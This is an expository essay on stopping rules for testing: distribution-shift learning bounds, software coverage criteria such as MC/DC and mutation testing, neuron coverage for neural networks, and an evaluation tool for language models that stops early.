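Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, studied learners that have plenty of labelled examples from an old distribution and few or none from the new one. The bound that came out of this work needs no limit on k, so it can cover entirely new cases. It has three terms. In the form that Stavropoulos (2026), in *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift*, gives, it is

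$$\text{new error}\ \le\ \text{old error}+\text{discrepancy}+\lambda$$

The old error is the learner's error rate on the old distribution. The discrepancy is the largest increase, from the old cases to the new ones, in the rate at which the learner disagrees with any one concept in the hypothesis class. The last term, λ (lambda), is the best joint error, which is the smallest sum of error rates on the old and new cases that any single concept in the class achieves.

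To prove the bound, let f be the concept that achieves λ. The learner gets a new case wrong only if f also gets it wrong or the learner disagrees with f. The rate at which they disagree is higher on new cases than on old ones by at most the discrepancy. On old cases, they can disagree only where one of them is wrong. The learner's error rate on new cases is therefore at most its error rate on old cases, plus the discrepancy, plus λ, which is the sum of f's error rates on old and new cases.

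The learner who holds "40 or more" has an error rate of 3 percent on the old cases. If the right concept is still "37 or more", λ is zero. The discrepancy is 45 percent, because "35 or more" differs from the learner's concept on five numbers, which make up 5 percent of the old cases and 50 percent of the new ones. The bound is therefore 48 percent, although the learner's actual error rate on the new cases is 30 percent. The bound is higher because the discrepancy covers every threshold that might be the right one.

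A tester can measure the error on the old distribution with random checks. In principle, she can also estimate the discrepancy without knowing any right answers on the new distribution, because it depends only on where concepts disagree. However, Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026) note in *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* that computing the discrepancy takes exponential time even for simple classes.

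But λ depends on the right answers to the new cases, so the tester can't generally estimate it without them. Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2024), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, prove this with two imaginary situations in which the new cases look exactly like the old ones. In the first, the right answers also stay the same, and λ is 0. In the second, every right answer is reversed, and λ is 1 because each concept is wrong about every case either before or after the change. Without the right answers to the new cases, an algorithm gets the same data in both situations and has to act the same way, even though a concept that is nearly always right in one is nearly always wrong in the other.

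Goldwasser and colleagues acknowledge that this example is contrived, but milder versions do occur. They mention programs that detect illegal images. If the law changes, the right answer for the same image can change.

Assuming a larger hypothesis class can make λ smaller, since a larger class is more likely to contain a concept that fits both old and new cases, but it also tends to increase the discrepancy. In the coin game, "get the coin" and "go right" agree throughout training and differ once the coin moves, so a class containing both has a large discrepancy. A class that contains everything a large neural network could compute would include rules that match the network on every tested case and differ from it on nearly all the new ones. The discrepancy would then be close to 1, making the bound useless.

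Stavropoulos showed in 2026 that a different training goal can almost eliminate one of the three terms. Usually, an algorithm minimizes mistakes on the old cases, and the remaining error counts towards the bound. Stavropoulos instead trains the learner so that its rate of disagreement with each concept in the class exceeds that concept's own error rate by at most a small margin. The error on the new cases is then at most λ plus the discrepancy and the margin. This helps when no concept in the class fits the old cases well, but the tester still has to assume that λ is small.

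### Accepting or rejecting the new cases

Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan avoid computing the discrepancy by letting the algorithm reject the new distribution. They call this model testable learning with distribution shift, or TDS learning. The algorithm receives labelled examples from the old distribution and unlabelled ones from the new, then either rejects the new cases as a whole or accepts them and outputs a concept.

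The algorithm must meet two conditions, each with probability at least 1 − δ. Soundness means that if it accepts, its concept has an error rate of at most ε on the new distribution. When no concept in the class fits every case, the limit is ε plus a multiple of λ. Completeness means that it accepts if the old and new cases have the same distribution. Without completeness, an algorithm could be sound by always rejecting. An algorithm that meets both conditions may still reject a harmless shift.

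One of their main results is an algorithm for TDS learning of halfspaces, which are thresholds on a weighted sum of features. For example, a bank might approve a loan if the applicant's income minus twice her debts is above a certain amount. With d features, the algorithm runs in time d<sup>O(log 1/ε)</sup>. It assumes that the old cases follow a standard Gaussian distribution, the multidimensional version of the bell curve, and that one halfspace gives the right answer to every old and new case. It assumes nothing about how the new cases are distributed.

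If the labelled examples include both answers, the algorithm can locate the boundary between "yes" and "no" very precisely. It then counts how many new cases fall in the narrow zone where the answer is still uncertain, and rejects if there are too many. If nearly all the examples have the same answer, they don't show where the boundary is, so the algorithm would give that answer every time. This is safe only if few of the new cases lie far out, where the boundary might be. To check this, the algorithm compares the averages of the features, their squares, their products and so on in the two distributions, and rejects if any differ too much.

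The table gives some of their other results. A monotone rule never changes its answer from "yes" to "no" when a case gains a feature. A convex region contains every point between any two of its points.

| Right concept | Old cases | Must one concept fit every case? | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halfspace | Gaussian | Yes | d<sup>O(log 1/ε)</sup> steps |
| Halfspace | Gaussian | No | about d<sup>O(1/ε²)</sup> steps |
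| Decision tree of size s | Random yes-or-no features | No | d<sup>O(log(s/ε))</sup> steps |
| Monotone rule | Random yes-or-no features | Yes | At least 2<sup>0.04d</sup> examples |
| Convex region | Gaussian | Yes | At least 2<sup>0.04d</sup> examples |

Assuming a perfect fit makes a great difference. When ε is 1 percent, log(1/ε) is about 4.6, while 1/ε² is 10,000. For halfspaces without a perfect fit, Stavropoulos proved that a broad family of algorithms needs an exponent of order at least 1/ε, or about 100, to meet a stricter soundness condition.

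The last two rows of the table are impossibility results that apply to every algorithm when d is large enough and ε and δ are at most 10 percent. With 1,000 features, 2<sup>0.04d</sup> is about 1.1 trillion examples. Algorithms can learn both kinds of concept with far fewer examples when the distribution stays the same, so most of the examples are needed to certify the result on a new distribution.

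These algorithms produce their own concept, but a tester usually has a finished network. Stavropoulos describes a 2024 test that works for any concept, including one a network has already learned. The tester multiplies the network's answer to each case by the case's features and by products of several features, then compares the average results on old and new cases. If the averages match closely enough, the discrepancy is small, so the network's error on new cases is at most its old error plus λ and a small margin.

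This test needs only the network's answers, so the network can be arbitrarily complicated. But the right concept must be simple enough for low-degree polynomials to approximate it closely from above and below, as they can for halfspaces and small decision trees. A tester has no obvious way of knowing whether "harmful advice" is such a concept when the features are words. The number of averages is also a problem, because 10,000 features give more than 400 trillion products of four different features.

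*Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues, 2025) gave the first efficient TDS algorithms for concepts that are themselves neural networks. For networks with one hidden layer of standard smooth units, the running time is polynomial if the old cases are bounded and well behaved. For deeper networks with more general units, it includes a factor of roughly 2 to the power of k√k · 2<sup>t−1</sup>/ε, where k is now the number of units in the first hidden layer and t is the number of layers. If we ignore the hidden constants, a network with 100 such units, three layers and an allowed error of 0.1 gives a factor of 2<sup>40,000</sup>. Today's language models have far more units and layers.

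### Answering only where the rivals agree

Suppose the right concept is a cutoff on a continuous scale. All the examples up to 3 were "no" and all those from 5 upwards were "yes", so the cutoff is between 3 and 5. Every cutoff in that gap gives "no" for 2 and "yes" for 6, so the learner can answer both with certainty. For 4, some possible cutoffs give "yes" and others "no", so the learner abstains.

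The learner's answers outside the gap are right under any distribution. If every future case is a million, "yes" is still right, even if no earlier case was above 10. If every future case lies between 3 and 5, the learner is useless because it abstains every time, but it still makes no errors. By contrast, the reweighting calculation gives no guarantee for a number absent from testing.

Learning theorists call this reliable learning. The agreement region is where every concept that fits the examples gives the same answer, and the disagreement region is the rest. Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2023) explain in *Reliable learning in challenging environments* that the agreement region is the largest region where a learner can be sure of the answer. In the disagreement region, at least two concepts that fit all the examples give different answers, and either could be the right one.

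A tester can use the same reasoning to give a partial verdict. If she knows a pupil is using a cutoff, and the pupil has answered 3 and 5 correctly, she can pass the pupil on everything outside the gap between those numbers and keep testing inside it. A separating set, such as 36 and 37 for thresholds on the whole numbers, leaves no gap, so the agreement region is the whole range.

The agreement region again depends on the hypothesis class. If the pupil's rule could have a single exception, the region after those two answers would contain only 36 and 37.

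The more new cases fall in the disagreement region after a shift, the less often a reliable learner can answer. Balcan and colleagues proved limits on the share of new cases in this region for some pairs of distributions, such as two log-concave distributions (a family that includes the Gaussian) when the concept is a linear boundary. They also extended the method to imperfect data by keeping every concept that makes at most a chosen number of mistakes on the examples. This keeps more concepts, so the agreement region shrinks.

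A large neural network can fit all its examples and still give almost any answer to a new case. If the tester's class includes everything the network could compute, the agreement region contains little beyond the tested cases. To certify more, she would need a proven limit on the rules that training can produce, which none of these results provides. In practice, she could train several networks and trust them where they agree. But networks trained on the same data can make the same mistake, just as programs written by separate teams can fail on the same difficult case.

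### Allowing a few mistakes

A learner that answers only when it is certain can end up answering almost nothing. Suppose the concept is an unbroken range of numbers, and every example so far has fallen outside it. The range could lie in any gap between the examples, so a reliable learner has to abstain on every new number.

Goldwasser and colleagues found that a learner can do better if it is allowed a few mistakes and can look at the new cases, without their answers, before deciding which to answer. In this example, it abstains on all the new cases in any gap that contains more than, say, five of them, and answers "no" everywhere else. The right range lies within a single gap, so the learner either abstains on every new case in that gap or makes at most five mistakes.

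The general model is called PQ learning, after the old distribution P and the new distribution Q. With a probability of at least 1 − δ, the share of old cases on which the learner abstains plus the share of new cases it answers wrongly must be at most ε. No fixed limit can apply to abstentions on new cases, because all of those cases might be unlike anything the learner has seen. However, the abstention rate can rise from old cases to new ones by no more than the share of cases that would have to change to turn P into Q. If that share is 10 percent and the learner abstains on 1 percent of old cases, it will abstain on at most 11 percent of new ones.

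Their algorithm, Rejectron, starts with a concept that fits all the labelled examples. It then searches the hypothesis class for a rival that agrees with this concept on those examples but disagrees with it on many of the new cases. From then on, the learner abstains wherever the two disagree. Rejectron repeats the search and stops when no rival disagrees with the concept on more than a fraction ε of the new cases, not counting those on which the learner already abstains.

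This works because the right concept is also in the class and fits the examples. If the learner still answered more than a share ε of the new cases wrongly, the right concept would be such a rival, and the search would not have stopped.

The guarantee requires many more examples than ordinary learning does. By the formula of Goldwasser and colleagues, even a class as simple as thresholds requires about 1.2 million labelled examples and as many unlabelled ones for the learner to have, with 95 percent confidence, at most 2 percent wrong answers on new cases and at most 1 percent abstentions on old ones. They also proved that for some classes the number of examples must grow with 1/ε², so reducing ε tenfold requires a hundred times as many. If even the best concept is wrong on a small share η (eta) of old and new cases, no learner can guarantee a combined rate of wrong answers and abstentions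 below the order of √η. When η is 1 percent, that is about 10 percent.

Rejectron also needs a perfect search of the class, which can take too long even for simple concepts. In 2026, Klivans, Patel and colleagues proved that PQ learning and TDS learning are equally hard when nothing is known about the old distribution. An efficient algorithm for halfspaces in either model would solve a long-standing problem in learning theory that many researchers believe is intractable.

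They avoided this problem for halfspaces by letting the learner ask for the right answers to cases of its own choice before it receives the new ones. The learner can then learn efficiently without any assumption about either distribution.

Other researchers have made progress by assuming more about the old cases. The method in *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues, 2026) repeatedly removes groups of new cases that are much more common than they would be under the old distribution. When the old cases have random yes-or-no features, it is much faster than earlier methods at learning rules such as "A and B, or C and D".

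Abstaining can also cause harm. For example, Goldwasser and colleagues warn against using PQ learning to classify faces, because a program trained mainly on light-skinned faces could abstain much more often on dark-skinned people. They recommend collecting more varied examples instead, even at greater expense, or in some cases not using machine learning at all.

Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan (2022), in *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift*, adapted the search for rivals to real neural networks. They train new networks, the rivals, to agree with the original on its training data and to disagree with it as much as possible on a set of new cases. For comparison, they repeat the process with unseen cases from the old distribution. If the rivals disagree with the original much more on the new cases than on those from the old distribution, the original's training probably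 didn't settle how to answer the new cases. The method detected harmful shifts better than earlier methods, especially on small samples, down to ten new cases.

A tester could use this method to decide when an old verdict no longer applies and testing has to start again. Failing to find a rival that disagrees is much weaker evidence that the verdict still holds. Rejectron's guarantee depends on finding a rival whenever one exists, but training a network can miss one, so the original network could be wrong about the new cases even if none of the rivals learned to disagree with it.

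## Test coverage in software

Teachers and examiners can judge only from a learner's answers, but software testers can usually read the program they are testing. Many of their stopping rules depend on which parts of the program the tests have run. In *Software Unit Test Coverage and Adequacy*, Zhu, Hall and May call a rule for deciding when tests are enough an adequacy criterion. They define it as a function that takes a program, a specification of what the program should do and a set of tests, and returns "true" if the tests are enough. A criterion can also be a measurement, such as the percentage of the program's statements that the tests run, which becomes a stopping rule once a project sets a minimum. They note that in practice, testing commonly stops when the time or money runs out.

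### Five tests that reach every branch

Statement coverage, the simplest criterion, requires the tests to run every statement in the program. Branch coverage requires them to take every decision both ways. Suppose a shop's program takes 10 percent off the price if the customer is a member, then prints the price. One test with a member runs every statement, but branch coverage also requires a test with a non-member, which shows what happens when the program skips the discount. Path coverage is stricter still and requires the tests to follow every route from the start of the program to the end. Twenty decisions in a row have 40 branches but more than a million paths, and a loop can make the number of paths infinite.

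Fraser and Walkinshaw, in *Behaviourally Adequate Software Testing*, show how little these criteria can guarantee. Their short example program divides weight by height squared to get a person's body mass index (BMI), then compares it with a series of cutoffs. Five tests cover every branch and every path.

| Cutoff, in the order the program checks | Program's answer | Test that reaches it | BMI |
|---|---|---|---|
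| Below 18.5 | Underweight | 2.0 m, 70 kg | 17.5 |
| Below 21 | Normal | 1.9 m, 75 kg | 20.8 |
| Below 30 | Overweight | 1.8 m, 85 kg | 26.2 |
| Below 40 | Obese | 1.7 m, 90 kg | 31.1 |
| Anything else | Very obese | 1.6 m, 110 kg | 43.0 |

The program passes all five tests but contains an error. Its second cutoff is lower than the correct value of 25, so it classifies someone who is 1.75 m tall and weighs 70 kg, with a BMI of 22.9, as overweight. The tests don't reveal the error because none of them uses a BMI between 21 and 25.

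A tester who suspected the cutoffs could have found this fault with eight tests, one just below and one just above each of the four correct cutoffs, as with 36 and 37 for "37 or more". Branch coverage requires a test on each side of a cutoff, but those tests need not be close to it. It also doesn't reveal branches that the programmer forgot to write. Doctors judge children's BMI by age and sex, but this program has no branch for children, so a tester could reach 100 percent coverage without considering them.

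### Planting faults on purpose

Mutation testing measures whether tests can detect faults. A tool makes many copies of the program, called mutants, each with one small change, such as "less than" in place of "at most". A test "kills" a mutant if the mutant's output on that test differs from the original's. The mutation score is the share of mutants that the tests kill, excluding any that behave exactly like the original.

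If the tool changed the 21 in the BMI program to 25, it would happen to produce the correct program. To kill that mutant, the tester would need a test case with a BMI between 21 and 25, which would show her that the original program calls a healthy person overweight. But this works only if the tool makes such a change, and Fraser and Walkinshaw point out that nobody can be sure a given set of mutants represents all the faults that matter.

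In mutation testing, the mutants serve as the hypothesis class. *Testing by Means of Inductive Program Learning* (Bergadano and Gunetti) makes this explicit by defining a test set as adequate, relative to a list of alternative programs, if it distinguishes the program under test from every alternative that behaves differently. If the list includes a correct program, an adequate test set will reveal any fault. Most mutation tools make only one change at a time, so they also rely on the "coupling effect", the assumption that tests which catch simple faults will also catch complicated ones.

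Some mutants can never be killed. If a loop counts up from 1 and stops when the counter equals 10, changing "equals 10" to "is at least 10" has no effect on what the program does. No algorithm can identify all such mutants, so a tester who has killed 95 percent may not know whether the remaining 5 percent point to gaps in her tests.

### The rule for aircraft software

The US Federal Aviation Administration uses a standard called DO-178B, and now its successor, DO-178C, to approve airliner software. For software whose failure could be catastrophic, the standard requires modified condition/decision coverage, or MC/DC. Hayhurst and Veerhusen explain this requirement in *A Practical Approach to Modified Condition/Decision Coverage*. A decision is an expression that comes out true or false, and its conditions are the simple true-or-false parts within it. The tests must make every decision and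 every condition true at least once and false at least once. They must also show, for each condition, that changing it alone can change the decision's outcome.

Suppose a plane should deploy its thrust reversers if it is on the ground (A) and either the pilot (B) or an automatic system (C) has commanded it. The decision is "A and (B or C)". Three conditions have eight combinations, but four tests are enough for MC/DC.

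| Test | A | B | C | A and (B or C) | (A and B) or C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | True | True | False | True | True |
| 2 | True | False | False | False | False |
| 3 | True | False | True | True | True |
| 4 | False | True | False | False | False |
| Not run | False | False | True | False | True |

Tests 1 and 4 differ only in A and have different outcomes, so A affects the outcome independently. Tests 1 and 2 show the same for B, and tests 2 and 3 for C. For a decision with n separate conditions, MC/DC needs about n + 1 tests, while testing every combination takes 2<sup>n</sup>. Some avionics code has decisions with 36 conditions or more. With 36 conditions, MC/DC needs about 37 tests instead of about 69 billion. NASA tells its software teams to use MC/DC when testing every combination isn't practical.

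The last column of the table shows an error that the four tests miss. If a programmer misplaces the brackets and writes "(A and B) or C", the program passes all four tests but would deploy the reversers in mid-air whenever the automatic system signaled for them. Hayhurst and Veerhusen found that MC/DC tests are good at catching a single wrong operator, such as "or" for "and", and usually catch a single wrong condition, but they found no clear pattern in when the tests catch misplaced brackets.

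With luck, the tester would have chosen the row marked "not run" instead of test 4 and caught the mistake. The resulting set also satisfies MC/DC, because that row differs from test 3 only in A. Either set leaves four combinations untried, so 16 different rules fit its results, and 15 of them are wrong.

MC/DC mainly checks tests that engineers have already written from the requirements. If those tests leave some code unexercised, the engineers may have missed a requirement, or the program may contain a function nobody intended. In a 1999 survey that Hayhurst and Veerhusen cite, 74 percent of respondents in the aviation software industry called the cost of MC/DC substantial or nearly prohibitive. But a case study of satellite software found that MC/DC was not much more expensive than weaker kinds of coverage, and that the extra tests exposed important errors.

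### A test that would prove a program correct

In 1975, John Goodenough and Susan Gerhart sought a much stricter criterion, under which a successful test would imply that the program has no errors. Zhu and colleagues explain that such a criterion would need two properties, which Goodenough and Gerhart called reliability and validity, though psychologists use those words differently. A criterion is reliable if a program passes either all or none of the test sets that satisfy it. It is valid if, for every error in a program, at least one of those test sets would reveal it.

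If a criterion is both reliable and valid, a program that passes one satisfactory test set has no errors. Reliability means that the program would pass every other satisfactory set too, and validity means that a program with an error would fail at least one of them. MC/DC is not reliable, since the faulty program passes one of the two sets of four tests above and fails the other. Reliability alone isn't very useful, because a criterion is also reliable for a faulty program if all its test sets miss the same bug.

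William Howden showed in 1976 that no computable criterion can have both properties for all programs. A short argument shows why. For any program M, we can write a second program that, given a number n, runs M for n steps and outputs 1 if M has finished and 0 if it hasn't. If the specification says that the second program should always output 0, then the second program is correct only if M never finishes.

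No computable criterion can always produce a finite set of tests whose success implies correctness. If one could, we could run its tests on the second program. A failure would show that M finishes, and success would show that it never does. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can determine whether every given program finishes. The second program may behave like Wittgenstein's pupil, and there is no general method for deciding how far to test it.

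The criteria in use are much weaker. Pezzè and Young (2007), in *Test Case Selection and Adequacy Criteria*, compare them to building codes. Few people would buy a house just because it meets the code, but many would avoid one that doesn't. Similarly, a test set that never runs a particular statement can't reveal a fault in it, but one that runs every statement may still be poor. They also warn that raising a coverage figure is much easier than designing good tests.

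### Whether coverage predicts fault detection

Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014), in *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, tested the connection on five large Java programs, the biggest with 724,000 lines of code. They made 31,000 test suites by choosing at random from the tests the programs' developers wrote. For each program, they made 1,000 suites of 3 tests, 1,000 of 10, 1,000 of 30 and so on. They then measured each suite's coverage and the share of mutants it killed.

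Coverage had a moderate to strong correlation with the number of mutants a suite killed. But larger suites tend to have higher coverage, and among suites of the same size the correlation was only low to moderate. Stricter kinds of coverage, including a close relative of MC/DC, were no more informative than statement coverage. Inozemtseva and Holmes concluded that coverage is useful for finding under-tested parts of a program but should not be a target.

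A group led by Rahul Gopinath reached nearly the opposite conclusion in the same year. In about 250 Java projects, statement coverage was strongly correlated with the share of mutants killed, and accounting for the number of tests didn't improve the prediction.

Holmes and Gopinath later co-wrote *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set* (Chen, Gopinath and colleagues, 2020), which argues that researchers should not hold the number of tests fixed. Developers usually raise coverage by adding tests, and large suites with low coverage or small ones with high coverage are rare in practice. Comparing random suites of equal size therefore addresses a situation that developers seldom face. Chen and colleagues also used 231 real faults instead of mutants. They built suites by adding one test at a time, keeping only those that increased coverage, and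 the chance of detecting the fault rose with coverage. Suites that they built to kill mutants found more of the faults but also contained many more tests.

This reply seems right about how developers work, and it makes it more sensible to use coverage to choose the next test. But full coverage still isn't a good reason to stop testing, because none of these studies gives an upper limit on the error rate of a program with full test coverage.

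### Working out the program from its tests

In 1983, Elaine Weyuker proposed a different criterion, that tests are enough if their inputs and outputs alone would let someone work out what the program does. The five BMI tests fall far short of this. When Fraser and Walkinshaw gave them to an algorithm that learns decision trees, it produced a tree that ignored weight.

Bergadano and Gunetti turned the idea into a procedure for generating tests. Their software searches for an alternative program that fits all the tests so far, then for an input on which the alternative and the real program differ. It adds that input to the tests and repeats the search until no alternative is left. The resulting tests form a separating set. The procedure always ends if the list of alternatives is finite and the software can tell when two programs are equivalent. No algorithm can determine equivalence for every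 pair of programs, so theirs stops searching for a difference after a set time.

Fraser and Walkinshaw relaxed the criterion in 2012 by using Valiant's idea of a probably approximately correct learner. Their tool generates two sets of tests. An algorithm learns a model of the program from the first set and predicts the program's outputs on the second. If the predictions are accurate enough, the first set is approximately adequate. The tool searches for tests that score well on this measure and cover as many branches as possible. They tried it on 12 small Java programs and compared the results with those of tests generated only for branch coverage.

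| Program | Tests for branch coverage | Adequacy | Mutants killed | Tests for adequacy as well | Adequacy | Mutants killed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BMI calculator | 5 | 0.05 | 85% | 76 | 0.92 | 92% |
| Triangle classifier | 5 | 0.20 | 78% | 40 | 0.99 | 84% |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 11 | 0.11 | 42% | 52 | 0.52 | 29% |

The new test sets killed more mutants for 11 of the 12 programs. For the twelfth, the collision-avoidance program, the search used so much of its ten-minute limit on adequacy that it reached fewer branches. The new test sets were more than four times as large on average, but they also did better than random test sets of the same size for nine of the programs, so size doesn't fully explain the improvement.

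A larger study in 2015 covered 18 programs and had more mixed results. Testers often have too few cases to divide into two large samples, so Fraser and Walkinshaw switched to cross-validation. The algorithm learns from most of the tests, predicts the rest, and repeats this with a different group left out each time. Across all the programs, the adequacy score had no positive correlation with the share of mutants killed. When they excluded three programs whose mutants were easy to kill, the correlation was 0.59 for programs that output categories and 0.21 for those that output numbers. Branch coverage had stronger correlations, 0.93 and 0.59, even with those three programs included.

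The adequacy score can also be misleading when the tests all come from one part of the program. Fraser and Walkinshaw give an example of 76 BMI tests that include only underweight and normal-weight people. These tests score 0.97 because a model learned from some of them predicts the others very well, but they reach only two of the five categories. Fraser and Walkinshaw therefore also require branch coverage.

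Walkinshaw had met a similar problem in 2011 with a simulated client for SSH, a system for logging in to remote computers. He generated 42,410 random sequences of commands to train a model and another 42,410 to test it. Only eight of the test sequences were valid, so a model that rejected everything would have classified 99.98 percent of them correctly. The learned model accepted five of the eight and classified 99.99 percent of all the test sequences correctly. When Walkinshaw gave valid and invalid sequences equal weight, its score fell to 81 percent.

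Even a perfect score would show only that the tests reveal what the program does. A model learned from enough tests of the faulty BMI program would put the second cutoff at 21, and someone would still have to notice that it should be 25.

### Complete tests for machines with few states

A finite set of tests can prove that a finite-state machine behaves exactly as it should, if the tester can assume an upper limit on how many states it has. Such a machine has a limited number of internal states, and its current state and the input together determine its output and next state. M. P. Vasilevskii in 1973 and Tsun Chow in 1978 described how to build a complete test suite for these machines.

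A turnstile is designed to have two states, locked and unlocked. A coin should always light a lamp and leave the turnstile unlocked. A push should do nothing if the turnstile is locked, and otherwise let one person through and lock it again. The tester can reset the turnstile to its starting state, which should be locked. If the turnstile being tested has at most two states, three tests are enough to check that it works as designed.

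| Inputs after a reset | Correct outputs |
|---|---|
| Push, push | Blocked, blocked |
| Coin, coin, push | Lamp, lamp, opens |
| Coin, push, push | Lamp, opens, blocked |

The first push after a reset gets "blocked", and a push after one coin gets "opens", so the turnstile must have two states. It has no others, so a push always shows which state it is in. The final push in each test therefore shows which state the previous input left the turnstile in. The first test shows that pushing a locked turnstile leaves it locked, the second that a coin leaves an unlocked one unlocked, and the third that a push locks it again. These results cover every combination of state and input, so the turnstile will respond correctly to any sequence of coins and pushes, however long.

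A machine with a third state could pass all three tests and still be wrong. For example, it might count coins and lock itself again on the third. The tester needs six tests to rule out every faulty machine with up to three states, including one of three coins followed by a push.

In general, if the correct machine has n states and the real one may have up to m, the suite is

$$T=\{\,p\,x\,w:\ p\in P,\ |x|\le m-n,\ w\in W\,\}$$

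Here P is a set of input sequences that reaches every state and then tries every input there, x is any sequence of up to m − n further inputs, and W is a set of sequences that distinguishes the correct machine's states. For the turnstile, W contains only "push". Each extra state allows x to be one input longer, which multiplies the number of tests by roughly the number of possible inputs. Testing the turnstile takes 3 tests for two states, 6 for three and 12 for four. Allowing for twenty extra states takes about 3 million tests.

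Limiting the number of states serves the same purpose as limiting how late Wittgenstein's pupil could change his rule. A turnstile that locks on its thousandth coin needs about a thousand states to keep count, so a tester who can rule out that many states can also rule out that fault. She may be able to justify the limit for a simple device from its circuit diagram, but this is much harder for ordinary software, since a single 32-bit counter has more than 4 billion possible values. State machines can still provide the correct answers for testing a learned system, as they did for a language model that researchers trained on taxi routes.

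### Neural networks

Statement coverage is almost useless for a neural network, which stores what it has learned in numbers called weights rather than in code. The program that runs the network multiplies the input by the weights, adds up the results, applies a simple function and repeats this for each layer. It runs the same statements whether a picture shows a cat or a lorry, so a single picture can cover nearly all of the code.

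In 2017, Kexin Pei and colleagues proposed neuron coverage as a substitute, along with a testing tool called DeepXplore. A neuron counts as covered if its output exceeds a chosen threshold t on at least one test:

$$\text{neuron coverage}=\frac{\text{number of neurons with output above } t \text{ on some test}}{\text{number of neurons}}$$

If one picture activates 400 of a network's 1,000 neurons and a second activates 300, including 200 of the same ones, their combined coverage is 50 percent.

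Neuron coverage records whether each neuron has been active during testing, but a network's output depends on which neurons are active together. A hundred neurons have up to 2<sup>100</sup> on/off combinations, and two tests could cover every neuron while trying only two of them. Youcheng Sun and colleagues adapted MC/DC to networks in 2018 to test how neurons in one layer affect those in the next. Their criterion is stricter, but like MC/DC it samples a tiny share of the combinations.

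The evidence on neuron coverage is discouraging. In 2019, Zenan Li and colleagues reported no strong correlation, with natural inputs, between a test set's coverage and the number of mistakes it revealed. They suggested that earlier successes came from searching for adversarial inputs, which are ordinary inputs with small changes designed to fool the network, and not from the coverage itself. In 2020, Fabrice Harel-Canada and colleagues generated tests that deliberately increased neuron coverage. These tests found fewer defects, looked less natural and pushed the network's answers towards particular categories. Using neuron coverage as a target could therefore make a test set worse.

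Measures of how varied the tests are have better evidence behind them. Zohreh Aghababaeyan and colleagues compared several in 2023, using five networks and four sets of images, and the most successful was geometric diversity. A separate, already trained network turns each test image into a list of features, which can be treated as an arrow in a space with many dimensions. If V is the matrix whose rows are these lists, the diversity of the test set is

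$$G=\det(VV^{\mathsf T})$$

Geometric diversity is the square of the volume that the arrows span. For two arrows of length 1, it equals 1 if they are at right angles, about 0.03 if they are 10 degrees apart, and 0 if they are identical, so a near-copy of an existing test adds almost nothing. Geometric diversity was much better than the coverage criteria at identifying test sets that revealed many faults, and faster to compute.

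The measure is more useful for choosing tests than for deciding when to stop. It can show which of two sets of 200 images is more varied, but it has no equivalent of 100 percent coverage. It also depends on the separate network detecting the differences that matter. If that network produces nearly the same features for a pedestrian with a white cane and one without, the measure will count the second picture as redundant.

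Coverage is most helpful in ordinary software when the branches correspond to distinctions people care about. If no test has reached the "obese" branch of the BMI program, the tester knows what kind of person to try next. In a neural network, one neuron may respond to several unrelated things, and a single concept may be spread over many neurons, so an inactive neuron rarely tells the tester which case is missing. Coverage also would not reveal a distinction the network never learned. For example, a network that treats wheelchair users as parked bicycles may have no inactive neuron that would reveal the mistake.

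## When evaluators stop testing a language model

People can't use coverage to decide when they have tested a neural network enough, so evaluators of language models usually fix the amount of testing in advance. They take a benchmark, a standard set of questions, and often ask each question several times because a model's answer to the same question can vary. This is expensive. In *Knowing When to Stop*, Pilditch (2026) gives the example of a suite of 200 tasks with 1,000 questions each, asked five times, which takes a million answers for a single model.

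Pilditch works at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models. In August 2026 the institute published optstop, his program for ending such tests early.

### When the score is precise enough

As the answers come in, optstop calculates a credible interval for the model's success rate. By default, this is a range that contains the true rate with a probability of 97 percent, provided that the statistical model behind the calculation is right. Testing stops when the distance between the lower end, θ<sub>L</sub>, and the upper end, θ<sub>U</sub>, is less than a width w that the tester has chosen:

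$$\theta_U-\theta_L<w$$

The default width is 0.05, so a model that is right about 80 percent of the time might end up with a range of 77.5 to 82.5 percent. Unlike the nursing exam, optstop has no pass mark, so it would keep testing an obviously poor model until the range had narrowed to the chosen width.

The program applies the rule at two levels. It stops repeating a question once it has a precise success rate for it. It also averages the results for a group of questions, usually one model's answers on one task, and stops the whole group when that average is precise enough, skipping any questions it hasn't reached. Like the nursing exam's single score, the average for a broad group can hide a serious weakness. Pilditch recommends a separate group for each factor that the tester varies and expects to matter, but this works only for factors the tester has thought of.

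Some groups would need an impractical number of answers to reach the chosen interval width. As a fallback, optstop stops when further answers would barely narrow the interval. Pilditch tried the fallback alone on simulated data, with deliberately loose settings. It cut the number of trials by 75 to 81 percent, whether the requested width was 5 percentage points, 1 point or half a point. A tester who asks for half a point should therefore check which rule ended the test, because the fallback doesn't guarantee that width.

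A stopping rule based on the width of the interval can end testing too early when a model rarely succeeds. Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a model can break into a certain kind of computer network. A model that succeeds once in a hundred attempts is dangerous, because anyone who runs it a hundred times has a 63 percent chance of at least one success. But a long run of failures produces a narrow interval near zero, so testing could stop before the first success. When measured success is below 1 percent, optstop multiplies the width by 5 before comparing it with w, so with the default settings the interval has to be narrower than 1 percentage point instead of 5.

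In a simulation with a true success rate of 0.65 percent, optstop without this adjustment stopped after 120 attempts and estimated the rate at 2.7 percent. With the adjustment, it continued for 910 attempts and estimated 0.8 percent. However, Pilditch had set the extra caution to begin at 10 percent instead of the default 1 percent. Because 2.7 percent is above the default cutoff, the program might have stopped at 120 attempts anyway with the default settings.

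### What early stopping saved

Pilditch also tested optstop in nine settings, covering low, medium and high performance on each of three kinds of score. For right-or-wrong scores, he used two older OpenAI models, which correctly answered about 5 percent of hard mathematics problems, 50 percent of advanced science questions and 83 percent of general academic questions. For the other two kinds, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 did writing tasks with different length limits. Each test had about 200 questions, each asked ten times. He ran all the trials and recorded where optstop would have stopped, so that he could compare the score at that point with the full score.

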